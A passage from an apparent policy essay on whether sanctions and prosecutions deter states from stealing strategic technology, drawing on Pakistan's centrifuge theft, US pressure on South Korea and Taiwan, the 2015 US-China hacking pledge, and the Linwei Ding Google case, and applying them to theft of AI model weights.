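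### The theft from Almelo

In 1972 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan joined FDO, a Dutch subcontractor of the company that ran a centrifuge plant at Almelo. According to EFSAS (2021), a think tank that studies South Asia, he visited the plant without authorisation and in 1975 took centrifuge blueprints to Pakistan, along with contact details for nearly a hundred companies.

The list of companies may have been as valuable as the drawings, since Pakistan could not make many of the parts. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, reports that in January 1980 a Dutch parliamentary commission criticised lax security. The commission also found that Khan had ordered enrichment equipment from Dutch firms and could still get sensitive materials through his contacts after he left. Pakistan later replaced its first centrifuges with a model adapted from a German design, which the Carnegie Endowment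 (2005) says could spin twice as fast.

Pakistan had started its bomb programme in 1972, before Khan stole anything, and had hoped to get plutonium from a French reprocessing plant. France backed out of that sale in 1978 under American pressure. By then Khan's centrifuges offered another route to a bomb, which no single foreign supplier could block. The theft therefore probably saved Pakistan more time than the year or two that espionage saved the Soviet Union.

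The Dutch authorities may have known about Khan in time to stop him. Ruud Lubbers, the economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said 30 years afterwards that he had received information about the thefts. According to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, he said the CIA wanted Khan left free so it could follow him and learn more. This is one politician's recollection, but if it is right, the authorities had identified Khan and gave up a chance to punish him in exchange for intelligence.

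A Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. He won on appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not retry him because they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken. Pakistan's president had meanwhile renamed the country's enrichment laboratory after him. WISE International reports that Khan kept visiting the Netherlands in the 1990s.

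### A penalty that came and went

The first of the American sanctions laws dates from 1976, the year after Khan took the blueprints. The laws penalised states for what they did with nuclear technology, however they had obtained it, and not for theft itself. The announced penalties could therefore only deter Pakistan from using the stolen designs.

The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off most American aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment without accepting international inspections. The Glenn Amendment of 1977, which Congress later extended, penalised states that tested a nuclear device. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 applied only to Pakistan. It barred military sales and new economic aid unless the president certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device (Carnegie Endowment, 2001).

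President Carter cut aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment in 1979, after Pakistan imported equipment for its enrichment plant at Kahuta. The loss was small. Dawn's *The cat-and-mouse game of US sanctions on nuclear Pakistan* puts it at $40 million. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million, which Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 Congress allowed President Reagan to waive the amendment, and he agreed to provide $3.2 billion over six years. Pakistan continued work at Kahuta while receiving about $530 million a year, 13 times the sum withheld in 1979.

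The Pressler Amendment was less tough in practice than it sounds, because it let Pakistan keep receiving aid while enriching uranium, as long as the president was willing to certify each year that it had no finished device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so through 1989. In October 1990, 20 months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify, which cut off aid about halfway through a second package of roughly $4 billion.

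| Date | Change in the penalty |
|---|---|
| October 1990 | The United States stops military sales and new economic aid |
| 1995 | Congress exempts most economic aid from the Pressler Amendment |
| May 1998 | Pakistan tests nuclear devices, and President Clinton imposes further sanctions |
| October 1998 | Congress allows one-year waivers, except for military aid, military sales and sensitive exports |
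| December 1998 | Clinton uses the waiver |
| October 1999 | Congress allows waivers without a time limit |
| September 2001 | President George W. Bush waives the nuclear sanctions after the 11 September attacks |

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Clinton urged Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, not to follow and offered him aid and arms in return. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May. Sharif knew the law required sanctions, so he was defying a clear threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* lists what the law cut off, including American support for loans from international lenders, private bank lending to the government and exports of controlled technology. Food and humanitarian aid were exempt. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) traces how Congress then loosened the sanctions. The first waiver came just over six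 months after the tests.

Pakistan lost a good deal of aid and weaponry in the 1990s but kept its bomb. American pressure may still have influenced how open it was about having one. Bell's (2023) review of the history of American nonproliferation policy includes Pakistan among the countries that made deals with Washington to keep their arsenals opaque, and Pakistan did not test until India had.

### Would a steadier penalty have stopped Pakistan?

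Pakistan may have wanted the bomb so much that no plausible sanction would have deterred it. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later started the programme as president, said that if India built a bomb, Pakistan would match it even if its people had to eat grass. Six years later Pakistan lost a war with India and, as a result, lost East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where more than half its people lived. After that defeat and India's subsequent test of a nuclear device, Pakistan's government had reason to think that it was fighting for survival.

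The other explanation is that Washington would not keep the penalty in place because it wanted Pakistan's help with something else. Zia could dismiss $400 million because he knew the Americans needed him badly. In the deterrence inequality, the size of the penalty, S, hardly mattered in the 1980s because t, the chance that Washington would impose it, was close to zero.

The dates make it hard to choose between these explanations. The United States suspended the penalty during the 1980s, when Pakistan was still working towards a bomb, and restored it once Pakistan could build one, or nearly could. Pakistan's refusal to disarm in the 1990s is weak evidence of whether firm sanctions ten years earlier would have stopped it, because states are more reluctant to give up what they have than what they hope to get. Its decision to test in 1998 is better evidence of determination, although it was responding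 to India's tests and had seen the United States drop its sanctions once before.

A loss of $40 million was too small to stop a country that was prepared to go hungry for a bomb. A ten-year ban on weapons, aid and international loans might have worked, particularly because Pakistan was poor and had a Soviet army on its border, but nobody tried it. Pakistan also had technical help from China, including, American officials believed, a bomb design. The case shows that a state will defy a penalty it expects the punisher to drop, but not how the same state would respond to a severe penalty it expected to last.

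### South Korea cancels a French plant

South Korea tried to buy bomb technology openly, so the United States learned of the effort early and could threaten South Korea before the equipment arrived. Strategists use the term compellence for threats meant to make someone stop or undo an action. They usually consider it harder than deterrence because the target has to back down visibly.

President Park Chung-hee wanted a bomb because he doubted that American troops would stay. In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. The historian William Burr's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* cites a 1974 report that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. His government was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant. American officials calculated that the plant would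 produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

The first American threats concerned electricity. In the summer of 1975, officials drafted instructions for the US embassy to warn Seoul against going ahead with the French plant. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the embassy would say the plant could jeopardise American help with nuclear power, particularly a loan for Kori II, South Korea's second American-built reactor. The ambassador, Richard Sneider, delivered the warning in August and also offered to support talks on a reprocessing plant shared by several countries.

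Seoul refused in September and again in October. Its officials said the plant was for study and asked why Japan could have a much larger one. Sneider replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border between the two Koreas. By November, State Department officials had concluded that the South Koreans were partly bluffing. A document published by the National Security Archive records their impression that Seoul expected Washington to "back down and reverse our position". The officials recommended more pressure, and Kissinger agreed on 2 December.

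Sneider then widened the threat, asking the South Koreans whether they were ready to jeopardise their political and security partnership with the United States as well as nuclear cooperation. That month, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), Seoul asked for details of the nuclear help it could expect if it cancelled. A CIA report summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* says Park ended the negotiations with France in January 1976 to avoid friction with Washington. In December he suspended the weapons programme under immense American pressure.

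Denial deserves some of the credit for this success, because Park faced a supplier willing to abandon the sale as well as an ally threatening to punish him. A French official had told the Americans in June 1975 that there was little money in reprocessing and that France would accept a cancellation if someone reimbursed the company building the plant. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, also pressed Seoul. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that together they had delivered a "knockout blow".

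South Korean scientists retained some interest. In 2004 the government admitted that some of them had, without telling inspectors, separated plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched uranium in 2000. The experiments were small, and the country has not built a bomb.

### Taiwan stops, and stops again

Taiwan was harder to restrain. In 1972 the CIA estimated that Taiwan intended to develop the capability to make and test a nuclear device, and that a research reactor bought from Canada could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) documents how the United States confronted Taiwan's government in 1976, 1977 and 1978, each time over new signs of forbidden work.

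In September 1976 the American ambassador demanded that Taiwan do no reprocessing, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop. Within four months the Americans learned that a Taiwanese nuclear institute was discussing reprocessing technology with a Dutch firm. An inspector also found that someone could remove fuel from the reactor's storage pond through an exit that international safeguards did not cover. In March 1977 the United States set much harsher terms. Taiwan had to suspend the reactor, end work on making bomb materials, send its plutonium to the United States and abandon any research that American officials judged useful for a bomb. Chiang gave in. Taiwan shut down the reactor, officially for routine maintenance, and only a few people at the institute knew that this was a cover story.

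Much of the diplomatic correspondence remains secret, so the exact wording of the threats is uncertain. In 1973 American visitors warned that suspicious activity would endanger nuclear cooperation, on which Taiwan's planned power stations depended. A 1978 law also allowed Washington to suspend nuclear exports to any state that broke its safeguards agreements. The larger threat, the loss of American protection against China, did not need to be stated. In a 1972 estimate, the CIA predicted that Taiwan's leaders would think long and hard before endangering that protection. When the Americans returned in 1978 with suspicions about uranium enrichment, an angry Chiang complained that they treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", then gave them a new written assurance.

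The United States soon weakened its own position by recognising the government in Beijing in January 1979 and ending its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. At a defence symposium that January, a senior Taiwanese official argued for nuclear weapons, saying Taiwan "need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others strongly opposed him, but research continued. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) describes the aim as being able to build a device within a few months, presumably too quickly for Beijing or Washington to intervene.

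The CIA knew about the work because it had recruited the deputy director of the nuclear institute, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi. In January 1988 it smuggled him out of the country. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* credits Chang's information with leading to the American pressure that closed the programme. American officials then visited the institute and found a shielded laboratory for handling radioactive material, which broke Taiwan's earlier promises. They insisted that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory and shut down the reactor. Taiwan complied and handed over its heavy water, which the reactor needed.

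Taiwan shows that a threat may need constant enforcement. Chiang's promises in 1976, 1977 and 1978 did not end the research, and the American threats worked only because inspectors and a well-placed spy kept finding it, which made q in the inequality unusually high. If Chang had kept quiet, Taiwan might have reached its goal without openly defying the United States.

### Why dependence made the threats count

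Park and Chiang wanted a bomb mainly as insurance against the United States abandoning them. If building one drove the United States away, they would lose its protection years before they had a bomb, if they ever got one. The penalty would therefore have taken away the security that the bomb was supposed to provide. The more they feared for their survival, the more they wanted the bomb, but also the more they dreaded losing American protection while they built it. The optimistic prediction about deterrence requires this kind of penalty, which grows with the value of the prize.

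Pakistan never faced a threat of this kind. It lost American weapons and money, but it had not relied on American troops to keep India out, and the United States had not prevented its defeat in 1971. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller studied American policy towards both Pakistan and Taiwan and concluded that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. South Korea in late 1975 fits this description well, because it had thought Washington would back down.

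Using protection as leverage can backfire. Park had started his programme because he feared abandonment, and threatening to abandon him could have convinced him that he was right. Lodal and Elliott warned Kissinger that stopping the French sale would not remove South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a bomb. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, argues more generally that anyone choosing between inducements, sanctions and force should consider the dangerous reactions each might provoke as well as its chance of success. Restraint had to leave Park better off than defiance, and the Americans reduced the danger by offering nuclear cooperation and keeping their troops in South Korea.

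These cases are weaker evidence about AI if the bomb would not have been decisive for South Korea or Taiwan. The Nautilus Institute's article argues that Park wanted it mostly for political and symbolic reasons. A few Taiwanese bombs might have deterred an invasion, but could not have let Taiwan dictate terms to China or ignore the United States. Park and Chiang gave up something they considered vital to their security, which is evidence against the claim that penalties always fail when the stakes are very high. But the bomb would not have made them immune to the penalty, as a decisive AI model could.

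### The states that never tried

Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and the best-known cases may be systematically misleading. The political scientist Nicholas Miller addressed this problem in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He examined whether states that depended on the United States for trade and security became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes after Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. He analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

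Nicholas Miller of Brown University found that, since the late 1970s, the threat of American sanctions had deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but sanctions had not stopped programmes that were already running. The states that started programmes despite the threat were insulated, inward-looking regimes with little to lose from American sanctions. Miller notes that nearly a dozen countries started bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the following decades.

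Miller explains the contrast by a selection effect. When a threat of sanctions succeeds, there are no sanctions to count, and often no programme either. Suppose 20 states want a technology, and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five go ahead, are sanctioned and continue anyway. A researcher who looks only at those five will conclude that sanctions never work, although the threat stopped three-quarters of the states that wanted the technology.

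Other changes could also explain the decline. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. Exporters began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s, which made the equipment harder to buy. Many of the countries most interested in a bomb had already started by 1980. Dependence on the United States is also hard to interpret, because a country under American protection has less need of a bomb, whether or not anyone threatens it. Miller's data help to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the protection because they cover the decades before and after the new laws, but they do so only partly, since other things changed at the same time.

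Famous thefts such as Khan's prove that some states will steal despite the penalties they expect, but we can't tell from them how many others those penalties deter. An argument built on these thefts therefore has the same flaw as a study of sanctioned states.

The selection effect does not prove that deterrence works against theft either. Threats may have kept many states from trying to steal, or hardly any. Miller could look for deterred states because a nuclear weapons programme needs reactors, factories and hundreds of specialists, so historians have a fair idea of which countries started one. Nobody has a comparable list of states that were able to steal a strategic technology and wanted to, so his test cannot yet be repeated for theft.

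Even a high success rate might not reassure the owner of a decisive AI model much, because one theft could be enough. In the invented example, five states still went ahead. The selection effect also implies that the states that aren't deterred will be those with the least to fear from the punisher.

### A rival that needs little from the punisher

The states best able to steal a closely guarded AI model are great powers with large intelligence services. For the United States, the obvious example is China. It has its own nuclear weapons and does not rely on American protection, so Washington cannot threaten to withdraw that protection, the prospect that frightened Park and Chiang. Burr (2007), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought even the success in Taiwan offered little encouragement about quick progress with Iran, a much weaker country than China.

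A great power resembles Pakistan in that the United States usually wants something else from it. Washington needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan, and it needs a great power for trade, crisis management and agreements on other weapons. Cutting off such a large economy would also hurt American companies. A great power could therefore reasonably expect Washington to drop a severe penalty or never impose it. The Soviet Union in the 1940s is a closer comparison, because after the Second World War it depended on the United States even less than Pakistan did.

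A rival that needs foreign chips is still somewhat dependent, since the punisher can threaten to cut off the supply. But a restriction that applies whether or not the rival steals gives it no extra reason to refrain. To keep sanctions effective, Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief for states that make a bargain. He also suggests that policymakers put nonproliferation ahead of other disputes instead of withholding relief until the state changes its behaviour in many areas. By the same logic, a government that has already cut off a rival's chips for other reasons has lost much of its leverage, unless it is willing to restore the supply if the rival refrains from theft.

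The threats to South Korea and Taiwan also came while there was still time to stop their programmes. About 15 months passed between the first American intelligence on South Korea's programme and the cancellation of a plant that France had not yet delivered. Taiwan could show that it had complied by handing over its heavy water and letting inspectors see that its reactor had stopped. A state that has copied a model cannot prove that it kept no other copy, and Dutch prosecutors could not recover even Khan's paper documents. Pressure after the theft would therefore achieve little, so the threat has to persuade the rival before it steals, when the model's owner may not even know that an operation is under way.

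## The 2014 indictments of Chinese officers and the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

China needs far less from the United States than South Korea or Taiwan did in the 1970s, yet in September 2015 it promised to stop commercial hacking after Washington threatened sanctions. This is the best-documented attempt to use law, sanctions and norms to stop a great power from stealing technology, because both governments stated their positions in public and a private company counted the break-ins before and after the promise. The stolen material came mostly from ordinary industries, such as metals, solar panels and aircraft, and no single theft would have decided who held power.

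### From indictment to pledge

American officials had complained about Chinese hacking for years without attracting much public attention. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published evidence that Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had been stealing from companies on a large scale. President Obama prepared to raise the matter with Xi Jinping, China's new president, that June. Then Edward Snowden leaked documents about America's own hacking, which made the complaint harder to press.

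On 19 May 2014 American prosecutors announced charges against five officers of the unit. In *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the Department of Justice called these the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The Next Web (2014) lists the six victims as the nuclear company Westinghouse, three metal producers (U.S. Steel, Alcoa and Allegheny Technologies), the American subsidiaries of the solar company SolarWorld, and a steelworkers' union. The officers were in China, where no American court could reach them. China warned that the charges endangered its cooperation with the United States.

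A month later Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese national working in the aerospace business. He had told military hackers in China which files to steal about two American aircraft, the C-17 transport and the F-35 fighter. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) reports that Chinese officials took this little-noticed arrest more seriously than the charges against the officers. This is plausible because Su was in custody and could talk. But the claim comes from a book co-written by John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division at the time and had reason to think its cases mattered.

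In April 2015 Obama added a financial penalty. *Executive Order 13694* allowed the Treasury to freeze the American assets of people responsible for serious hacking and forbade Americans to do business with them. It covered the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, as well as foreign companies that knowingly used the stolen secrets. A Chinese manufacturer that built a product from stolen designs could lose its American customers and banks. This lowers B in the deterrence inequality, because a stolen design is worth less to a company that can't sell the product to Americans.

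At the end of August, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. Obama confirmed the threat on 16 September, nine days before he was due to meet Xi in Washington. According to the White House's *Remarks to the Business Roundtable and a Question-and-Answer Session* (2015), he promised measures to show that this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". He also hinted at escalation, saying that the United States was still the best at hacking and that many countries would have serious problems if it went on the offensive, though he said he wanted to avoid that. According to NDTV's *Obama Warns China on Cyber Spying Ahead of Xi Visit*, someone familiar with White House thinking had said the day before that no sanctions would come before the visit, because they would cause a diplomatic disaster. Beijing therefore had a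 chance to settle the matter at the summit and good reason to expect sanctions if it didn't.

The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments* reports that, just before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, China arrested several hackers on a list supplied by the Americans. On 25 September 2015 the two governments agreed that neither would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) also describes a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue, but no inspections or penalties for breaking the agreement.

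The White House transcript *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015* (2015) shows that both leaders thought the commitment was limited. Obama said he would watch whether actions followed words, and that he could still impose sanctions, though only on individuals and organisations, not on governments. According to Obama, Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, also committed itself to the norm against commercial hacking, so a member that broke it would now be breaking a promise to many governments.

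### What FireEye counted

The best available measurement of what China did next is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (June 2016), which covers 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye identified 262 network compromises by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, counting only cases in which the hackers got into a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

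According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, a drop of over 90 per cent. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. The monthly figures count compromises active at the time, so one long intrusion presumably appears in several months.

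FireEye's main finding was that the decline in intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their agreement. Intrusions fell further in the weeks before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity during the trip.

The company counted only the break-ins it found through its own products and investigations, and it acknowledged that its view varied between regions according to where it had customers. It identified hackers as Chinese by combining clues such as their tools, working hours, language settings and choice of targets, any of which a careful intruder can fake. Victims often discover break-ins late, so the figures for the last few months were probably too low, but that delay can hardly explain a fall that lasted two years. A more serious limitation is that a count of break-ins doesn't measure what the hackers took, and one intrusion that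 yielded an engine design could matter more than 50 that yielded nothing.

FireEye sold companies protection from hackers, so it had no commercial reason to announce that the best-known ones had become less active. That makes the decline itself easier to believe.

### Why the hacking fell

Several changes in China and in American policy could have caused the decline, and their dates rule out some of the simpler explanations.

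| Possible cause | Date | Relation to the decline that began in mid-2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's anti-corruption campaign | From January 2013 | Began more than a year earlier |
| Publication of evidence against Unit 61398 | February 2013 | More than a year earlier |
| Indictment of five officers; arrest of Su Bin | May and June 2014 | At about the same time |
| Sanctions order | April 2015 | Most of a year later |
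| Public threat to use the order against China | August and September 2015 | More than a year later |
| Creation of a military force for cyber operations | 31 December 2015 | About 18 months later |

The threat of sanctions cannot have started the decline in intrusions, because Obama had not yet made it. Its timing fits much better with the arrests, the last drop in intrusions before the summit, and the pledge itself, which all came within weeks of the threat. The indictments were close enough to the start of the decline to have contributed. But FireEye saw intrusions fall across its whole sample, including in countries outside the United States, and American charges over American victims gave China less reason to spare those countries.

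Chinese reforms may explain more. Xi was bringing scattered hacking units under central control, and in February 2014 he made himself head of a new body in charge of internet security. Although the largest military reorganisation came at the end of 2015, officers who knew Xi was watching may have become more careful before then. His anti-corruption campaign also targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. FireEye expected the campaign to reduce unauthorised hacking, which would include officers taking money to steal for companies.

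If this is right, Xi agreed to stop something he already partly wanted to stop. Companies, and perhaps some of the hackers, had received most of the benefit from the thefts, while the central government suffered the diplomatic damage. In the inequality, B was small for Xi, so even a modest penalty could outweigh it. The threat did influence a great power, but one that had little to lose by giving way.

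The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused, and still able to get into companies' networks. After a report exposed one group's favourite tool, the group built replacements designed to avoid detection. But other groups kept using the same tools for years, and FireEye found no sign of the coordinated change in methods it might have expected if Beijing had ordered everyone to hide better. Some hackers had moved on to other countries. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), a researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky described a group that had apparently ended a series of attacks on American energy companies and turned to government targets in Russia and former Soviet republics.

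American pressure probably secured the pledge and accelerated a decline that Chinese reforms had helped start. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much each contributed to the decline.

### The thefts resume

The restraint lasted about two years at most. In late 2017 and early 2018, American researchers began to report that Chinese hacking for trade secrets was increasing again. Some thought the work had passed from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. Part of the earlier decline may therefore have been a pause during the handover.

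In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of stepping up economic espionage. The administration used these findings to justify its first round of tariffs on Chinese goods, so it had an interest in finding against China. Better evidence came from prosecutors, who have to be ready to prove their claims in court.

In November 2017, US prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese company, Boyusec, with stealing from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. Hinck and Maurer date the alleged hacking from 2011 to May 2017, so it would have continued well after the 2015 pledge. Researchers had linked Boyusec to China's Ministry of State Security, but the indictment did not accuse the Chinese state, which allowed Beijing to deny involvement. Boyusec disbanded a month later.

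On 20 December 2018, the Justice Department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. The South China Morning Post identifies them as alleged members of APT10, a hacking group based in China, and Hinck and Maurer link them to the MSS. They allegedly broke into companies that ran computer systems for hundreds of other businesses, which let them reach many victims through each break-in. The US government now openly accused China of violating the 2015 agreement, and 12 allies publicly condemned its behaviour. According to the indictment, the hacking lasted from 2006 to 2018, so it apparently continued through the earlier indictments, the sanctions order and the pledge.

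The promised penalty did not follow. In 2018 the Justice Department wanted to sanction several Chinese companies, but press reports at the time said the Treasury resisted because it feared making the trade war worse. By then the United States and China had placed tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of each other's goods. The tariffs cost China more than the threatened sanctions would have, but they responded to a long list of trade complaints. Beijing could not expect to have them lifted just by stopping the hacking, whereas in 2015 it could avoid sanctions by changing that one policy.

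Export restrictions did offer one way to penalize a beneficiary of theft. In autumn 2018 the Commerce Department restricted exports to a Chinese semiconductor company that prosecutors accused of conspiring to steal American technology. That case didn't involve hacking, so the 2015 pledge would not have covered it.

### Whether charges change behaviour

Hinck and Maurer's study is the fullest count of American charges against hackers linked to foreign states. They found 24 cases from 2014 onward against 93 people, including some accused of online influence campaigns. Seven cases concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. Eight of the 24 involved the theft of trade secrets or other intellectual property. Only 6 per cent of those charged had been arrested, and none of them was a high-ranking official.

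They judge from the record so far that charges do not harm a hostile state enough to persuade it to stop. The FBI seems to have agreed about North Korea. Weeks after a North Korean hacker was charged in 2018, it warned American companies that the country would keep attacking financial institutions. Security specialists interviewed by TechTarget after a run of indictments in 2020 and early 2021 had not seen attacks decline, though some thought the charges made the hackers' work harder.

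The selection effect that Miller described for sanctions applies here too, because a hacker who turned down a job for fear of prison does not appear in the study. Hinck and Maurer did not compare states that faced charges with similar states that didn't, so they cannot measure what the charges prevented. They can show that several states continued hacking after prosecutors had charged their hackers, in some cases repeatedly.

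Prosecutors also have other reasons to charge people they will probably never arrest. An indictment can settle an argument about who carried out an attack, because it sets out evidence the government claims it can prove. Prosecutors can also use charges to respond to companies that want the government to act. Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic from 2011 to 2013, and the 2016 charges were largely a response to the banks' demands. Publishing a group's methods in an indictment helps other victims defend themselves. Charges can also provide a basis for sanctions or give allies something to support, and they show which acts the United States considers unacceptable.

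Some of these purposes could reduce theft without deterring the state itself. Many governments use contractors and criminals who hope to travel or find better jobs abroad, and who have more choice than serving officers. Karim Baratov, a hacker who helped Russian intelligence break into Yahoo, was living in Canada and received five years in an American prison. Cases like his may deter other recruits, but they are unlikely to deter PLA officers who never leave China.

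In FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019), Carlin says that criminal action alone "was never the strategy" and calls for more penalties on companies that benefit from stolen secrets. His successor, John Demers, argued that a norm against commercial theft did exist, because 90 per cent of the economic espionage cases charged in the previous eight years involved China, which to him meant that the rest of the world was not doing it. The figure is weak evidence for this, because it also depends on which thefts American investigators looked for and which governments Washington was willing to accuse.

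Charges are also slow. Prosecutors charged Russian officers in the summer of 2018 over the 2016 hacking of the Democratic Party, and that October they charged Chinese intelligence officers over hacking that had ended in 2015. Investigators need evidence they can show in public, the same requirement that protected Theodore Hall from prosecution after he spied at Los Alamos. A delay of two or three years may be tolerable when the stolen item is an engine part, but someone who stole a leading AI model could finish using it and build a better one before a grand jury heard the case.

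Repeated charges with no further consequences could even make theft seem more acceptable. Hinck and Maurer cite an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. A state may come to see indictments the same way after dozens of its officers have been charged and have lost little except some freedom to travel abroad.

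### The exception for national security

The 2015 agreement prohibited theft from companies only when the purpose was commercial. Obama explained this distinction a week before Xi arrived. He said that every state, including his own, gathers intelligence, and that the United States would try to stop Chinese spies from obtaining its secrets but understood that they would keep trying. He said stealing companies' secrets for commercial use was different, and called it an act of aggression. The United States could hardly have demanded a broader ban, because it had no intention of giving up its own spying on foreign governments and armed forces.

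The United States applied this distinction even when it was the victim. In 2015 it discovered that hackers, probably working for Chinese intelligence, had taken the records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that handles government employment. Hinck and Maurer note that the Justice Department brought no charges over the theft, apparently because officials regarded it as ordinary espionage. The legal response was therefore milder than for thefts from steel companies, even though the stolen records could have helped China identify American spies.

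A thief's purpose is also hard to establish from outside. FireEye often saw groups take data, such as navigation technology, that could serve companies and the armed forces equally well. It could not classify these thefts without knowing who used the files afterwards. Su Bin's hackers took military aircraft designs from private contractors. If China had stolen them after September 2015 purely to strengthen its air force, it could have argued that the theft did not break the agreement.

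A leading AI model falls in this uncertain area. A private company trains it and sells access to it, but an intelligence service could use it to find weaknesses in software, and an army could use it to plan operations. A state that copied the weights for its armed forces could truthfully say that it did not intend to help its companies compete. If its companies later received the model, the victim would have to prove that the state had intended this from the start. The agreement covers only hacking, so it would not apply to theft by an insider, whatever the purpose, such as when Linwei Ding copied files at work as an engineer at Google.

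The 2015 sanctions order has a similar gap. Its clause on trade secrets applies to theft for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain, so it may not cover theft for military use. The United States could write a new order or use other laws, and prosecutors can still bring charges, as they did against Su. But neither China nor the United States ever accepted that stealing a company's technology for national security was wrong. Because other governments openly admit to doing this, a state loses little of its reputation by doing it too.

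Extending the 2015 norm to AI models would require the United States to restrain its own intelligence agencies. If a Chinese laboratory were close to a model that could give China a decisive advantage, those agencies would want to learn all they could about it, and might want a copy. The United States would struggle to keep a promise to leave such a model alone, and China would have even more trouble believing it. The two governments might instead agree that each could spy on the other's progress but not copy the weights. However, an intruder with enough access to study a model closely could often copy it too, and the owner might never find out whether the intruder had done so.

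The financial penalty that China took seriously in 2015 would also be a much weaker deterrent. Sanctions on whoever benefits from a theft work best against a company that needs foreign customers, banks or suppliers, but an army that runs a stolen model on chips it already has does not need to sell anything.

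## US penalties for taking AI technology, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets. Ding was living in the United States and could be brought to court, unlike the Chinese officers they had charged ten years earlier, who never were. His case is the fullest test so far of what American law can do about stolen AI technology, because it has led to a jury trial, a partial acquittal, a prison sentence and sanctions on five Chinese companies.

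### What Ding copied

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 to study and joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account. According to NDTV Profit, the files covered Google's own AI chips, the networking hardware in its AI supercomputers, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. This technology is used to train models, but the charges did not concern any model's weights. To use the chip designs, a recipient would have needed engineers, a factory and probably years of work, much as Kurchatov needed reactors before he could use what Fuchs had told him.

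While copying the files, Ding was also arranging a career in China. Mint reports that a start-up called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. In one document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that he had seen some of this behaviour in other cases, "but not quite as blatantly".

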